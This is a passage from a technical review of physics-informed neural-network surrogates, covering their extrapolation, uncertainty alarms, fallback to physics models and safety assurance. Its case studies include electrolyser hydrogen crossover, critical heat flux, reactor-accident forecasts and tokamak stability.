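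A prediction can satisfy a physical law exactly and still be inaccurate. For example, a network can conserve water exactly by predicting two of three flows and computing the third as the remainder. If one predicted flow is 0.5 kg/h too high, the remainder is 0.5 kg/h too low, so the balance still closes even though both flows are wrong.

*A Physics-Chemistry-Informed Neural Network (PCINN) for Real-Time Spatial-ALD Coverage Prediction* (2026) measured how much a built-in law helps. Spatial atomic layer deposition (ALD) coats a surface with a thin film as the surface moves through zones of reactive gas. A network predicts the gas concentration near the surface, and the model then calculates coverage by integrating known chemical equations over the time the surface spends in the zone. That time is the zone's width divided by the surface's speed, so known physics accounts for most of the effect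 of surface speed on coverage. The speed of the gas curtain between zones affects coverage through the gas concentration, which the network has to learn.

| Extrapolation | R² with built-in chemistry | R² of plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Surface speed: trained up to 0.5, tested from 0.8 | 0.90 ± 0.13 | −0.16 ± 1.01 |
| Curtain speed: trained up to 2, tested from 4 | −7.9 ± 5.1 | −7.8 ± 3.3 |

The values are means and standard deviations over eight random starting points, with R² computed on a logarithmic scale. The chemistry helped only in the direction where it determined the answer. A developer who tested only surface speed might have concluded that the model extrapolates well in general.

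### Hydrogen crossover up to 200 bar

The most direct test of these designs on an electrolyser is Kim, Kang and Byun's *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Real-Time Hydrogen Crossover Prediction in PEM Electrolyzers* (2025, heavily revised in March 2026). They collected 184 measurements of hydrogen in oxygen from eight publications, reading many of the values off graphs. The data cover six types of membrane, pressures from 1 to 200 bar, temperatures from 25 to 85 °C and current densities from 0.05 to 5 A/cm².

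Their formula extends the one used for the illustrative electrolyser. Henry's law, by which the amount of dissolved gas is proportional to its pressure, gives the hydrogen concentration at the membrane. Fick's law, by which gas diffuses in proportion to a difference in concentration, gives the flow through it, with an added term for transport that depends on current. This term has two empirical coefficients, fitted to experiments separately for each membrane. The last step is the gas balance.

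The revised version compares a residual model, a penalty-trained network and a plain network. The first two each have three hidden layers of 128 tanh units. Kim and colleagues trained on pressures up to 80 bar and tested at 120, 160 and 200 bar.

| Model | R² at 200 bar | Root-mean-square error at 200 bar (points) | Mean absolute error, 120–200 bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual model | 0.974 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
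| Penalty-trained network | 0.722 | 2.1 | 1.10 |
| Plain network | 0.587 | 2.6 | 1.52 |

The third column follows from R² and the standard deviation of the measurements at 200 bar (4.04 points), which can be calculated from the errors and scores in the earlier version.

The residual model clearly did best, and the penalty helped much less. Over the three test pressures, the residual model's error grew by 0.006 points per bar, compared with 0.017 for the penalty-trained network and 0.020 for the plain network. Kim and colleagues conclude that a soft penalty does not change how a network fails outside its training data. One would expect this result if the penalty compares the network with the formula only at the training points, as the loss in the earlier version appears to do. Evaluating the formula at 200 bar as well would have taken almost no extra computation and tested the penalty more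 fairly.

#### The formula's own score

The comparison has no fourth row for the formula alone. In cross-validation on the 184 measurements, the formula alone had an R² of 99.47%, and the residual model had 99.57%. Adding the network reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.19 to about 0.17 points of hydrogen.

Kim and colleagues do not report the formula's score at 200 bar, but their other figures put a floor under it. The formula's mean squared error over all 184 measurements is 0.0371, which makes a total of 6.8. In the worst case, all of that error falls on the eight measurements at 200 bar. The mean squared error there would be 6.8/8 = 0.85, the root-mean-square error 0.92 points, and

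R² ≥ 1 − 0.85 / 4.04² = 0.948

The formula alone therefore accounts for at least 1.68 of the 1.95 points (86%) by which the residual model outperforms the plain network at 200 bar. The formula may even have been more accurate than the residual model. If its errors were spread evenly over the pressures, its R² would be well above 0.974.

This argument assumes that the formula had the same coefficients in both tests, but the revised version does not specify which measurements were used to fit them. If the fit included measurements above 80 bar, the floor applies, but the residual model had some information about the test pressures, so the test was not pure extrapolation. If the fit stopped at 80 bar, the test was pure extrapolation, but the floor does not apply and the formula's contribution is unknown. Publishing the formula's predictions for the eight points would show how much it contributed.

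Speed is also a weak reason to add the network. Kim and colleagues say the formula takes about 10 milliseconds per prediction, and they cite a standard that allows a hydrogen sensor 30 seconds to respond. A residual model must also evaluate the formula for each prediction, so it cannot be faster than the formula alone.

#### Twenty-four points from one laboratory

*Experimental and simulation study of H2 crossover in PEM water electrolysis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides all the measurements above 80 bar. Its 24 points cover eight currents at each of three pressures, for one type of membrane at 25 °C, which is cooler than commercial electrolysers usually run.

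Kim and colleagues found that nearly all the differences were statistically significant. At 120 bar, the residual model's advantage over the penalty-trained network just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.055). These tests treat the points as independent, but neighbouring points on a curve share the same cell, sensor and calibration, so the data are effectively three closely related curves. The tests can show that the plain network went wrong on this cell, but not how accurate the residual model would be on another cell, even one with the same membrane.

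#### Agreement between networks

Kim and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the spread of predictions across 100 copies of each model, each trained from a different random starting point. For the residual model, the spread was 0.014 points, while the error was 0.167 points. An interval of ±1.96 times the spread would be ±0.027 points, about a sixth of the error it should cover.

The copies agree because they share the formula and differ only in a correction that training keeps small (λ is 2.0). If the formula is 0.5 points too low somewhere and no data there reveal it, all 100 copies will agree closely on a value about 0.5 points too low. Kim and colleagues list a 39-fold reduction in variance between training runs as an advantage. This reduction makes the model reproducible but is a poor measure of accuracy. They also propose that a plant fall back on the formula when the copies' predictions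 differ unusually widely, but this check would not catch an error in the formula.

#### What changed from the earlier version

The earlier version used a smaller network with two hidden layers and a fixed penalty weight of α = 0.3. Its headline R² of 99.84% came from 1,114 points, most of them interpolated. Kim and colleagues drew smooth curves through the measurements and added up to ten points between neighbouring measurements, keeping only those within 5% of the formula. They then split the enlarged set for five-fold cross-validation.

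| Model | R² on 184 measurements (%) | R² on 1,114 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics formula | 99.47 | 99.21 |
| Penalty-trained network | 98.91 | 99.84 |
| Plain network | 98.67 | 99.92 |
| Residual model (revised version) | 99.57 | – |

Interpolation reversed the ranking of the three models. The formula beat both networks on real measurements but came last on the enlarged set, where the network without any physics came first. Kim and colleagues attributed the improvement to denser data, but a simpler explanation is the leakage through interpolated points described in the section on reference data.

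The extrapolation test had a similar problem of attribution. The penalty-trained network alone scored 0.510 at 200 bar and the plain network 0.434. The advertised figure of 0.864 came from averaging the penalty-trained network's prediction with the formula's, half and half. Had the formula been perfect, the average would have halved every error of the network and given

1 − (1 − 0.510)/4 = 0.878

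The actual score was almost as high. The simplest explanation is that the formula was accurate at 200 bar and the network made the average worse, though cancelling errors could also produce this score. The text also gives a percentage error "near 1%" for the average, whereas the results table lists 6.53% over the three pressures.

The revision improved on the original by replacing the average with a trained residual model and the interpolated points with measurements. The two comparison networks' scores at 200 bar also rose, from 0.510 to 0.722 and from 0.434 to 0.587, which shows how much such results depend on training settings.

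### Critical heat flux with plenty of data and with nine points

Residual models have a longer record in predicting critical heat flux, the boiling limit from the section on tolerance bands. Engineers already have correlations for it, which are formulas fitted to experiments in heated tubes. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added learned corrections to two of them, the Biasi and Bowring correlations, and compared the results with purely learned models.

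The data covered only dryout, in which the film of water on the hot surface disappears, under conditions for which both correlations are valid. The inputs were tube diameter, heated length, pressure, flow rate and how far below boiling the incoming water was. One set of models was trained on 7,350 measurements and another on nine. Both sets were tested on the same random tenth of the data.

The learned part took three forms: an ensemble of 20 ordinary neural networks, a Bayesian neural network (whose weights are probability distributions instead of single values) and a deep Gaussian process (layers of a statistical model that predicts from similarity to known points). The table gives mean relative errors in per cent. Used alone, the Biasi correlation has an error of 6.9% and the Bowring correlation has an error of 6.8%.

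| Learned part | Training points | No correlation | With Biasi | With Bowring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 7,350 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| Bayesian network | 7,350 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 2.91 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 7,350 | 6.35 | 4.20 | 5.17 |
| Ensemble | 9 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Bayesian network | 9 | 89.6 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 9 | 62.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |

With plenty of data, the correlation made little difference to the better models' accuracy. It lowered the ensemble's mean error by about 0.1 percentage points but raised its largest error from 36% to 38% with Biasi and 41% with Bowring. Errors above 10% occurred in about eight of roughly 918 test cases without a correlation, and in six or seven with one. The conclusion that hybrids beat purely learned models "in all cases" is slightly too strong, because the Bayesian network did a little worse with Bowring than without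 it.

With nine training points, the purely learned models were useless, and two of them predicted nearly the same value for every input. The hybrids stayed in a reasonable range, but mainly because the correlation was already good. In three of the six hybrids, the learned correction made predictions less accurate than the correlation alone. The Bayesian hybrid with Biasi also tended to overpredict critical heat flux where the true value was low, which is the dangerous direction. An engineer with so few measurements would need to compare the hybrid with the correlation alone before using it. The results also depend on which nine points are drawn, and Furlong and colleagues used only one set.

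As in the hydrogen study, the spread of an ensemble with built-in physics understated its error. With nine points, the 20 networks that used the Biasi correlation had an average spread of 1.9% but an average error of 6.1%. The purely learned ensemble was far less accurate, but its 24% spread was a sign that its predictions were unreliable. The Bayesian hybrid with Biasi had the smallest average estimated uncertainty of the three Bayesian models, although it did worse than the correlation alone.

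Furlong and colleagues took more care than most to keep test data out of the base model. They rejected the look-up table that the nuclear industry commonly uses because its makers had built it from the same database that supplied the test cases. The two correlations are also fits to tube experiments, so some overlap with the test data may remain. The random split is an easier test than predicting an experiment from a facility that is absent from the training data.

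#### From a test set to a reactor code

Such a model is meant to run inside a program like CTF, which computes the flow and boiling of water between the rods of a reactor core. Furlong and colleagues call their ensemble with Biasi a competitive candidate for such a code, but they leave adding it to CTF for future work, so they measured all their errors on the model running alone.

Running inside CTF is a harder test. The inputs in the experiments are conditions measured at the tube inlet, but CTF calculates many of the conditions around a rod, and an error in the calculated flow becomes an error in the predicted critical heat flux. The training data also come from uniformly heated single tubes, while a core has bundles of rods that exchange water and heat unevenly. A developer would have to repeat the comparison with bundle experiments and derive a new 95/95 limit from the results, because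 the mean error of 1.85% in tubes does not provide one.

### When the law is wrong or incomplete

A physical law helps a surrogate outside its data only to the extent that the law holds there. The thinned membrane from the first section shows how a wrong law affects each design. Suppose the plant's leak has doubled to 0.02 A/cm², the formula still uses 0.01, and the developer has accurate measurements from the plant at 0.5 A/cm² and above but none below.

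| Model | Hydrogen at 0.5 A/cm² (%) | Hydrogen at 0.1 A/cm² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 3.85 | 16.7 |
| Penalty with α = 0.3, formula also applied at 0.1 | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| Residual model, correction constant below 0.5 | 7.4 | 20.2 |
| Exact gas balance with a learned leak | 7.4 | 28.6 |
| Plant | 7.4 | 28.6 |

The penalty pulls the network towards the wrong formula even where good measurements exist, and more measurements at the same points would not help. The residual model removes the error where it has data, but it applies the same 3.6-point correction at low load, where the formula is off by 11.9 points. The last design gets both values right because it builds in only the gas balance, which still holds, and learns the changed leak. If the developer had built in the old leak as a fixed number, the network would have been as wrong as the formula.

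An incomplete law can be harder to notice because it may fit the training data perfectly. For instance, the equations that Kim and colleagues list omit a catalyst reaction, found by Gawas and colleagues, that consumes leaked hydrogen at pressure differences above 25 bar. Suppose hydrogen equivalent to 0.010 A/cm² leaks through the membrane, the catalyst consumes 0.004, and the remaining 0.006 leaves with the oxygen. A formula without the reaction, fitted to the outlet gas, would underestimate the leak as 0.006 but still give the correct hydrogen content, 2.3% at 0.5 A/cm².

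If a higher pressure doubles the leak to 0.020 while the catalyst still consumes 0.004, the outlet gas contains 6.0% hydrogen. The leak in the formula doubles only to 0.012, so the formula predicts 4.6%. A residual network would not correct this error, because the formula had no error in the training data and the network learned a correction of zero. Whether a real catalyst behaves this way depends on the cell. The good scores at 200 bar suggest that the catalyst's effect was small or roughly proportional to the leak in the cell Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured. Kim and colleagues leave a different refinement for later, which is to account for hydrogen's departure from ideal-gas behaviour near 200 bar.

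Constraints can also be wrong through a simple mistake. The supplement to the earlier hydrogen study describes forcing the interpolated hydrogen content to rise with current density at fixed pressure, but it normally falls because oxygen dilutes the hydrogen. The mistake may be only in the description, but a network built with this rule would predict the lowest hydrogen content at low load, where it is normally highest and most dangerous.

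Laws for ageing deserve particular care, because years may pass before anyone can check them. *Modeling Membrane Degradation in PEM Electrolyzers with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) trains a network with two differential equations, one for the thinning of the membrane and one for the cell voltage over time. The thinning follows a first-order law, which in its simplest form is

dδ/dt = −kδ, so δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(−kt)

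where δ is the thickness and k the rate of wear. A model of this kind could supply the thickness that the surrogates in earlier sections lacked as an input.

However, the exponential form is an assumption. A 100 µm membrane that loses 1 µm in its first 1,000 hours would be 95.1 µm thick after 5,000 hours under the exponential law and 95.0 µm thick if it wore at a constant rate, a difference too small to detect with ordinary measurements. After 50,000 hours, the thicknesses would be 61 and 50 µm. If the leak starts at 0.01 A/cm² and is inversely proportional to thickness, the hydrogen content at 0.5 A/cm² would then be 6.2% under the exponential law and 7.4% under constant wear. A network trained on the first 5,000 hours would fit the data very well and satisfy whichever equation its developer had chosen.

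## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and returning to the physics model

Input limits and built-in physical laws do not stop every unfamiliar case from reaching a surrogate. Software can therefore run a further check with each prediction:

1. Compute the surrogate's prediction.
2. Compute a score for how unfamiliar the case is.
3. Compare the score with a threshold that the developer fixed beforehand.
4. Accept the prediction if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise fall back, usually by running the physics model.

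The developer has to set the threshold before seeing the new cases, because anyone who adjusts it afterward can make the accepted cases look as accurate as they want.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, which an earlier section used to draw an ellipsoid around the training inputs, can also serve as the score. With two variables it is

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the two means in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. Suppose an electrolyser's training data average 65 °C and 1.0 A/cm², with standard deviations of 10 °C and 0.4 A/cm². The correlation is 0.8 because the stack usually runs hot at high load.

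| Query | z₁ | z₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 °C, 1.4 A/cm² | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 75 °C, 0.6 A/cm² | 1 | −1 | 3.16 |

Both queries are one standard deviation from the mean in each variable, so range limits could not distinguish them. D is three times as large for the second because the data contain few hot stacks at low load. A threshold of D = 3.03 would flag the second query. If the data were normally distributed, only 1% of them would exceed that threshold.

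### Ensemble spread

The other common score is the spread of an ensemble, the standard deviation of predictions from several copies of the network trained from different random starting points. The copies agree where the training data determine the answer, but extrapolate differently elsewhere.

The table shows invented predictions from five electrolyser networks trained on current densities of 0.5 A/cm² and above. In the last row, all five networks' predictions level off below that range, as predictions from tanh networks can.

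| Query (A/cm²) | Five predictions (% hydrogen) | Mean | Spread | Physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.1, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.06 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.9, 4.5, 5.2, 6.8, 9.1 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 (all level off) | 3.80, 3.80, 3.85, 3.90, 3.90 | 3.85 | 0.04 | 16.7 |

A threshold of 0.1 points on the spread would flag the second row and miss the third. Even in the second row, the spread is useful only as a warning. It is far too narrow to serve as an error bar, because the mean is off by 10.8 points.

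*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on surrogates for computer-aided engineering, explains why this can happen. Calculating the spread doesn't involve comparing new inputs with the training inputs, so developers have to test whether the spread grows on unfamiliar ones.

### Setting the threshold

Most developers set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores on familiar cases. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026) describes a geophysics surrogate that works this way. If the spread of five networks' predictions exceeds the 95th percentile found on validation data, the software sends the measurement to the full solver. About 5% of familiar cases then cause a false alarm, but setting the threshold this way does not measure how many errors go undetected.

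*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) instead uses harmful cases to set the alarm threshold for a learned controller of a local power grid. The alarm is based on ensemble disagreement. Zhang collects calibration cases in which the controller does clearly worse than a reference controller and sets the threshold at a low percentile of their disagreement scores. A threshold at the 5th percentile, for example, catches about 95% of those cases, but the method doesn't limit false alarms. It also needs examples of harm and works only if future harmful cases resemble them. Zhang sets a new threshold for each trained ensemble because the same amount of disagreement can mean different things in different ensembles.

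### Severe-accident forecasts returned to MAAP

Jeong and colleagues tested such a rule on their reactor-accident surrogate. Their 11,000 runs of the accident code MAAP all simulate a total loss of the water that cools pumps and other components, but differ in which safety systems fail and when operators intervene. The network receives ten pressures, temperatures and water levels, plus ten on/off signals for equipment and operator actions. It predicts the ten continuous variables 15 minutes ahead, then continues from its own predictions to the end of the 72 hours.

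On the 1,100 accidents held back from training, four networks trained from different random seeds had median R² values that averaged 0.947. On average, 3.8% of each network's forecasts failed (R² below zero).

To find these failures without running MAAP, Jeong and colleagues compute the Mahalanobis distance of every predicted state from the training states and average it over the T steps of the forecast:

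d = (1/T) Σ D(ŷ_t)

This method scores the network's output instead of its input, because a forecast that goes wrong often drifts into states that never occurred in training. For the reference network, a randomly chosen failed forecast had a larger distance than a randomly chosen successful one 89.5% of the time. This measure, the AUC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect alarm.

They set the threshold at the 40th percentile of the distances for 550 of the held-back accidents and tested it on the other 550. On average, the rule accepted 36.8% of the test forecasts and sent the rest to MAAP. For all four networks, none of the accepted forecasts had an R² below zero. The table gives the results for the reference network.

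| | Accepted | Sent to MAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 202 | 348 |
| R² below zero | 0 | 18 |
| Failed a temperature check | 26 | about 91 |

With no failures among 202 forecasts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/202), or 1.5%. This bound is somewhat optimistic, because Jeong and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after comparing several rules on the same accidents. Two looser thresholds had let through five to eight failures per network. Jeong and colleagues call the bound nominal and want to repeat the test on newly generated accidents.

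The last row of the table is more troubling because 13% of the accepted forecasts failed the temperature checks, compared with 21% of all 550. A forecast fails if its peak temperature at the core exit is wrong by more than 100 K, or if the temperature there reaches 1,477 K more than an hour too early or too late, or in only one of the two models. The average failure rate for accepted forecasts across the four networks was 8.8%. The distance predicted these failures barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 58%. An R² above zero is a lenient standard, and a forecast can meet it while getting the most important temperature wrong. Conversely, the forecast with the lowest R², −1.8, had a peak temperature only 39 K off. No accepted forecast missed a crossing of 1,477 K altogether.

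The rule also requires a lot of computation. It sends 348 accidents to MAAP to catch 18 failures by the R² criterion, or about 19 runs per failure. Even if the surrogate took no time, it could save at most 37% of the MAAP runs.

That saving is still hypothetical, because the network's on/off signals came from the MAAP record of the same accident. Some of them, such as the start of safety injection, depend on how the accident develops, so a user without a MAAP run would have to predict them. With an earlier training method, freezing the signals at their initial values lowered the median R² to −4.68.

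The distance rule does not remove the network's tendency to underestimate rising quantities, because a forecast can stay close to familiar states and still be too low. Because of this bias, Jeong and colleagues say the network is not "an instrument for establishing safety margins".

### A fusion surrogate and a new plasma shape

Vakhshouri (2026), in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, tested both alarms together with conformal error bars. The surrogates are for the tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Pressure rises steeply near the plasma's edge, and physics codes take minutes to hours to calculate how fast instabilities grow there.

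Vakhshouri works for dataquanta LLC, which has an interest in the result because it supported the study and its own surrogate is among those tested. But the main data set is public, and Vakhshouri committed to hypotheses and pass marks before seeing the results.

The main test used 38,879 simulated plasmas modelled on the European tokamak JET and an ensemble of five plain networks. On a random split, error bars meant to cover 90% of cases covered 89.9%. Their half-width was 0.016, while growth rates ranged from 0 to 0.59. The bars covered only 78.4% of the strongly unstable plasmas, but calibrating separately for each range of predicted growth rates raised that coverage to 88.4%.

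Vakhshouri then trained and calibrated the ensemble on plasmas with less triangular cross-sections and tested it on 11,664 plasmas with more triangular ones. Coverage fell to 85.3%. The table compares two remedies.

| Remedy | New physics runs | Coverage (%) | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.3 | – |
| Send flagged cases to the physics code | about 2,650 | 92.5 (cases kept) | – |
| Recalibrate the error bar | 10 | 91.5 | 0.055 |
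| Recalibrate the error bar | 30 | 90.3 | 0.026 |
| Recalibrate the error bar | 100 | 90.4 | 0.024 |

#### Routing or recalibration

Vakhshouri sent a case to the physics code if either its distance or its spread exceeded the 99th percentile of familiar cases. This rule sent 22.7% of the shifted cases and 1.9% of the familiar ones. The distance alarm flagged 22% of the shifted cases and the spread alarm flagged 2%, but the spread alarm was more precise, as 92% of the cases it flagged were outside their error bars.

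The coverage figures imply that about 61% of all flagged cases were inside their error bars, so the surrogate's answer would have been good enough. The routing analysis was also not pre-registered, so it is weaker evidence than the drop to 85.3%.

Recalibration leaves the network unchanged and computes a new error bar from the network's errors on a few simulations of the new shape. With 30 simulations, coverage averaged 90.3%, but it varied with which simulations were drawn. In the worst 5% of draws, coverage fell to about 82%, close to the 80.5% given by the Beta formula in the section on tolerance bands. A user who wants at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence could set the bar at the largest of the 30 errors, which would make the bar wider.

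When there are many cases of a new design, recalibration takes much less computation than routing them to the physics model. But it widens the error bar for every case, including those the surrogate already predicts well, and it requires simulations that represent the new design. Routing needs no simulations in advance, so it suits plants where unfamiliar cases can arise without warning.

#### Within every range but still unfamiliar

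Vakhshouri also ran the company's surrogate on plasmas from five real or planned machines. SPARC, ITER and NSTX were outside the training ranges for quantities such as magnetic field, current or size, so range limits would have caught them.

DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, was within range on all 15 of these global inputs, but the five networks' outputs still differed because of its pressure profile. Their spread was 0.053, above the threshold of 0.030. Partway between the centre and the edge, DIII-D's pressure was 32% of its central value, while 95% of the training plasmas had more than 59% there. The software withheld its answer for DIII-D, as it did for the other four.

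This is a good argument for checking whole profiles as well as summary values. It does not show how wrong the rejected prediction was, because Vakhshouri had no matching physics-code results for these machines. A separate test with another physics code included one such comparison, for a JET plasma. The surrogate in that test predicted a growth rate of 0.11 where the code gave 1.81, and the spread was nearly six times its threshold. The distance alarm was useless there. It flagged all six real plasmas, including three from the training data, because almost all the training runs shared one geometry.

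#### Hypotheses that failed

Several pre-registered hypotheses failed. Vakhshouri had expected coverage to fall below 85% after the shape change, but it fell only to 85.3%. A more practical failure was that retraining on new simulations of cases where the networks disagreed saved only 10% of the runs compared with random choice (107 runs instead of 119), not the predicted 30% or more. Coverage in that experiment was also higher than predicted.

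The company's network did worse than the plain one at first, with an R² of 0.880 against 0.933. A finer grid near the plasma edge cut its error by 4%, short of the required 10%. With rescaled inputs, it reached an R² of 0.9325, 0.0005 below the pass mark.

Vakhshouri also withdrew an earlier claim, based on a rank correlation of 0.69, that the ensemble's spread tracks the size of the error. One network had not finished training when the ensemble was scored. Once all the networks were trained, the correlation on familiar cases was about zero.

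### What the alarms miss

A Mahalanobis distance overlooks gaps in the training data, as any ellipsoid does. It also weighs variables by how much they vary, not by how much they affect the output. As a result, it can recognise unfamiliar inputs without indicating which ones will degrade the controller's performance. In Zhang's tests on a simulated low-voltage grid, it detected unfamiliar episodes with an AUC of 96.7%, compared with 98.6% for the disagreement of an 11-network ensemble. But its rank correlation with the loss in performance was −0.16, compared with 0.61 for ensemble disagreement.

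Ensemble spread misses errors that all the networks share, as in the last row of the electrolyser table. How often this happens depends on the network design. Janssen and colleagues found that, in their chemistry surrogates, the spread of ordinary fully connected ensembles caught over 80% of the largest 1% of errors while flagging fewer than 20% of predictions. Ensembles that advance a compressed internal state had to flag a much larger share to catch as many, because their members' predictions were too similar.

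Both alarms have difficulty detecting small errors that accumulate. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, used a network for one part of a simulation of a collapsing star. Their distance alarm detected large errors almost perfectly (AUC 99.6%) but small ones only weakly (66%). A simulation with the alarm on never crashed, but its density had drifted 19.9% too low after 6,000 steps.

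*Hybrid Neural World Models* (Lakshmanan and Chopra, 2026) proposes an alarm that needs only one network. The network predicts a future state in one long step and again in two half-length steps, and a large difference between the two predictions is a warning. Sending the quarter of cases with the largest differences to the solver roughly halved the error. The alarm did better than chance in 53 of 54 tests. The exception was a bouncing ball with unusual gravity and bounciness, where the alarm's AUC was 44%, worse than choosing cases at random.

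None of these alarms would detect the thinned electrolyser membrane described in earlier sections, and returning to the physics model would repeat the error. The plant therefore still needs a hydrogen sensor.

### Routing by the decision

Many flagged inputs do not need the physics model because its answer would not change the decision. In *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing*, Tan, Rangwala and Maddix (2026) run the simulator only when the surrogate's error bar crosses the decision limit. With a 4% hydrogen limit and an error bar of ±0.3 percentage points, predictions of 3.1% and 9% can be classified as safe and unsafe without the simulator. For the electrolyser, only predictions between 3.7% and 4.3% would require the physics model, which correspond to current densities between about 0.45 and 0.52 A/cm².

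A wrong decision can then go unchecked only if the true value lies outside the error bar, so a 90% bar limits such mistakes to 10% of cases. In tests on six engineering data sets, Tan and colleagues' method made such mistakes in at most 2.4% of cases. The method also trains the network to make its error bars narrowest near the limit. For the lift of aircraft wing sections, it sent 7.4% of cases to the simulator, compared with 19.8% for ordinary conformal bars and 28.0% for bars based on ensemble spread.

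The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, so this method cannot replace an unfamiliarity check. For the earlier electrolyser surrogate that levels off at 2.8% hydrogen, the bar at 0.1 A/cm² runs from 2.5 to 3.1%, which is below the limit. The software would therefore accept the prediction, although the true value is 16.7%. It is safer to test for unfamiliarity first and apply the decision rule only to cases that pass.

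### What fallback costs

Even a correct alarm can cancel the speed gain. Thümmler and Kuroda express the cost of each case as a multiple of the solver's cost:

cost = g + d + (1 − d) · r

Here g is the cost of the alarm, r the cost of the network and d the share of cases sent back to the solver. The arrangement saves time only if the total is below 1, or

d < (1 − g − r) / (1 − r)

In their simulation, r was 0.17 and g was 0.39, so the alarm could send at most 53% of cases back to the solver before the speed advantage disappeared. It sent back a median of 96.8%, which made that part of the simulation 36% slower than using the solver alone. A better network barely helped, as two networks that differed fourfold in how long they ran without crashing had 98.1% and 99.7% of their cases sent back. These alarms were mostly justified, because the network's own errors had carried the simulation far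 from its training data.

False alarms become a bigger problem when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of familiar cases. Only about 8% of its alarms are then for unfamiliar cases, and operators may learn to ignore them. If a controller makes a prediction every second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 860 false alarms a day.

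Results at a single threshold don't show the trade-off between catching dangerous cases and limiting fallbacks to the physics model. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), another tokamak study, notes that its alarm would need further evidence before deployment, such as how many dangerous cases it catches at each fallback rate. A plant could then choose a threshold based on how disruptive each fallback would be.

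### When the physics model is too slow

In offline work, an alarm mainly causes delay. A safety analyst can wait for MAAP to run, and a designer can simulate a doubtful design overnight. A controller, however, must respond by a deadline. The conventional solver in the electrolyser control study from the first section could not keep up with the plant, so it could not serve as the fallback.

Some control problems are slow enough to fall back on a conventional calculation. Zhang's grid controller makes one decision per hour, and its fallback is a standard optimal-power-flow program that finds the cheapest settings within the grid's limits. The program optimises only one step ahead, so it cannot save battery charge for the evening peak. It does not depend on the training data, but it does need correct measurements. If an attacker has falsified them, which is one of the situations Zhang's alarm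 is meant to detect, the program's settings would also be based on false grid conditions.

Faster systems need a simpler fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an established design that combines a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller either uses classical control methods or stops the system. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes, it does not have to match the other controller's performance. For the electrolyser's cooling, it could be an ordinary feedback loop that increases the coolant flow as the measured temperature rises, which requires no prediction but might waste some pumping energy.

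The monitor has to switch early enough for the safe controller to recover. Suppose a wrong pump setting leaves 5 kW of excess heat in a stack with a heat capacity of 50 kJ/K. The stack then warms by 0.1 K per second. If the backup loop needs 20 seconds to take effect, the temperature rises by 2 K in that time, so the monitor must switch at least 2 K below the limit.

A safety margin can cover ordinary prediction errors, but it cannot replace returning to the physics model when inputs are unfamiliar. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) used a surrogate to keep a laser-heated surface below 800 K. At a sharp turn on a path unlike those in training, the surrogate underestimated the temperature by 91 K. Better-chosen training data cut this error to 1.4 K, and a margin of 13 K then prevented violations on all tested paths. That margin came from errors on held-out cases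 and would not have covered the original 91 K error.

If conventional control is not enough, the last resort is to put the system in a safe state, which differs between systems. An electrolyser cannot simply drop to low load, so it has to stop, and the operator may need to flush out the remaining gas with nitrogen. A reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, and shutting down a power grid would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent.

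How sensitive the alarm can be also depends on how disruptive the fallback is. A plant can tolerate frequent switches to a slightly less efficient feedback loop, but not 864 shutdowns a day. One solution is to switch to conventional control when the unfamiliarity alarm goes off, and to shut down only on a direct measurement, such as a hydrogen reading close to the limit.

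## Assurance practice in nuclear, industrial control and other critical infrastructure

Before a plant relies on a surrogate, its operator has to convince reviewers, such as a regulator, an insurer or an internal safety department, that using it is safe. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. Most published documents on AI in critical infrastructure are only advisory. Binding duties come mainly from general safety law, which applies whatever technology a plant uses, and in the European Union also from the AI Act.

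### Consequence and autonomy in nuclear plants

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly wrote *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They classify AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety and how autonomously the system operates.

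| | People can check the output before acting on it | People have little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety | Most freedom to deploy | Operator keeps the model maintained and controls changes to it |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Robust checks on every output | The AI has to work properly, or more robust systems have to limit the harm |

The reactor-accident surrogate from earlier sections belongs at the bottom left if analysts use it to help design safety systems. They have time to check its forecasts, but an unnoticed error could end up in the design. The network that set an electrolyser's coolant flows every second would be at the bottom right if nothing else protected the stack.

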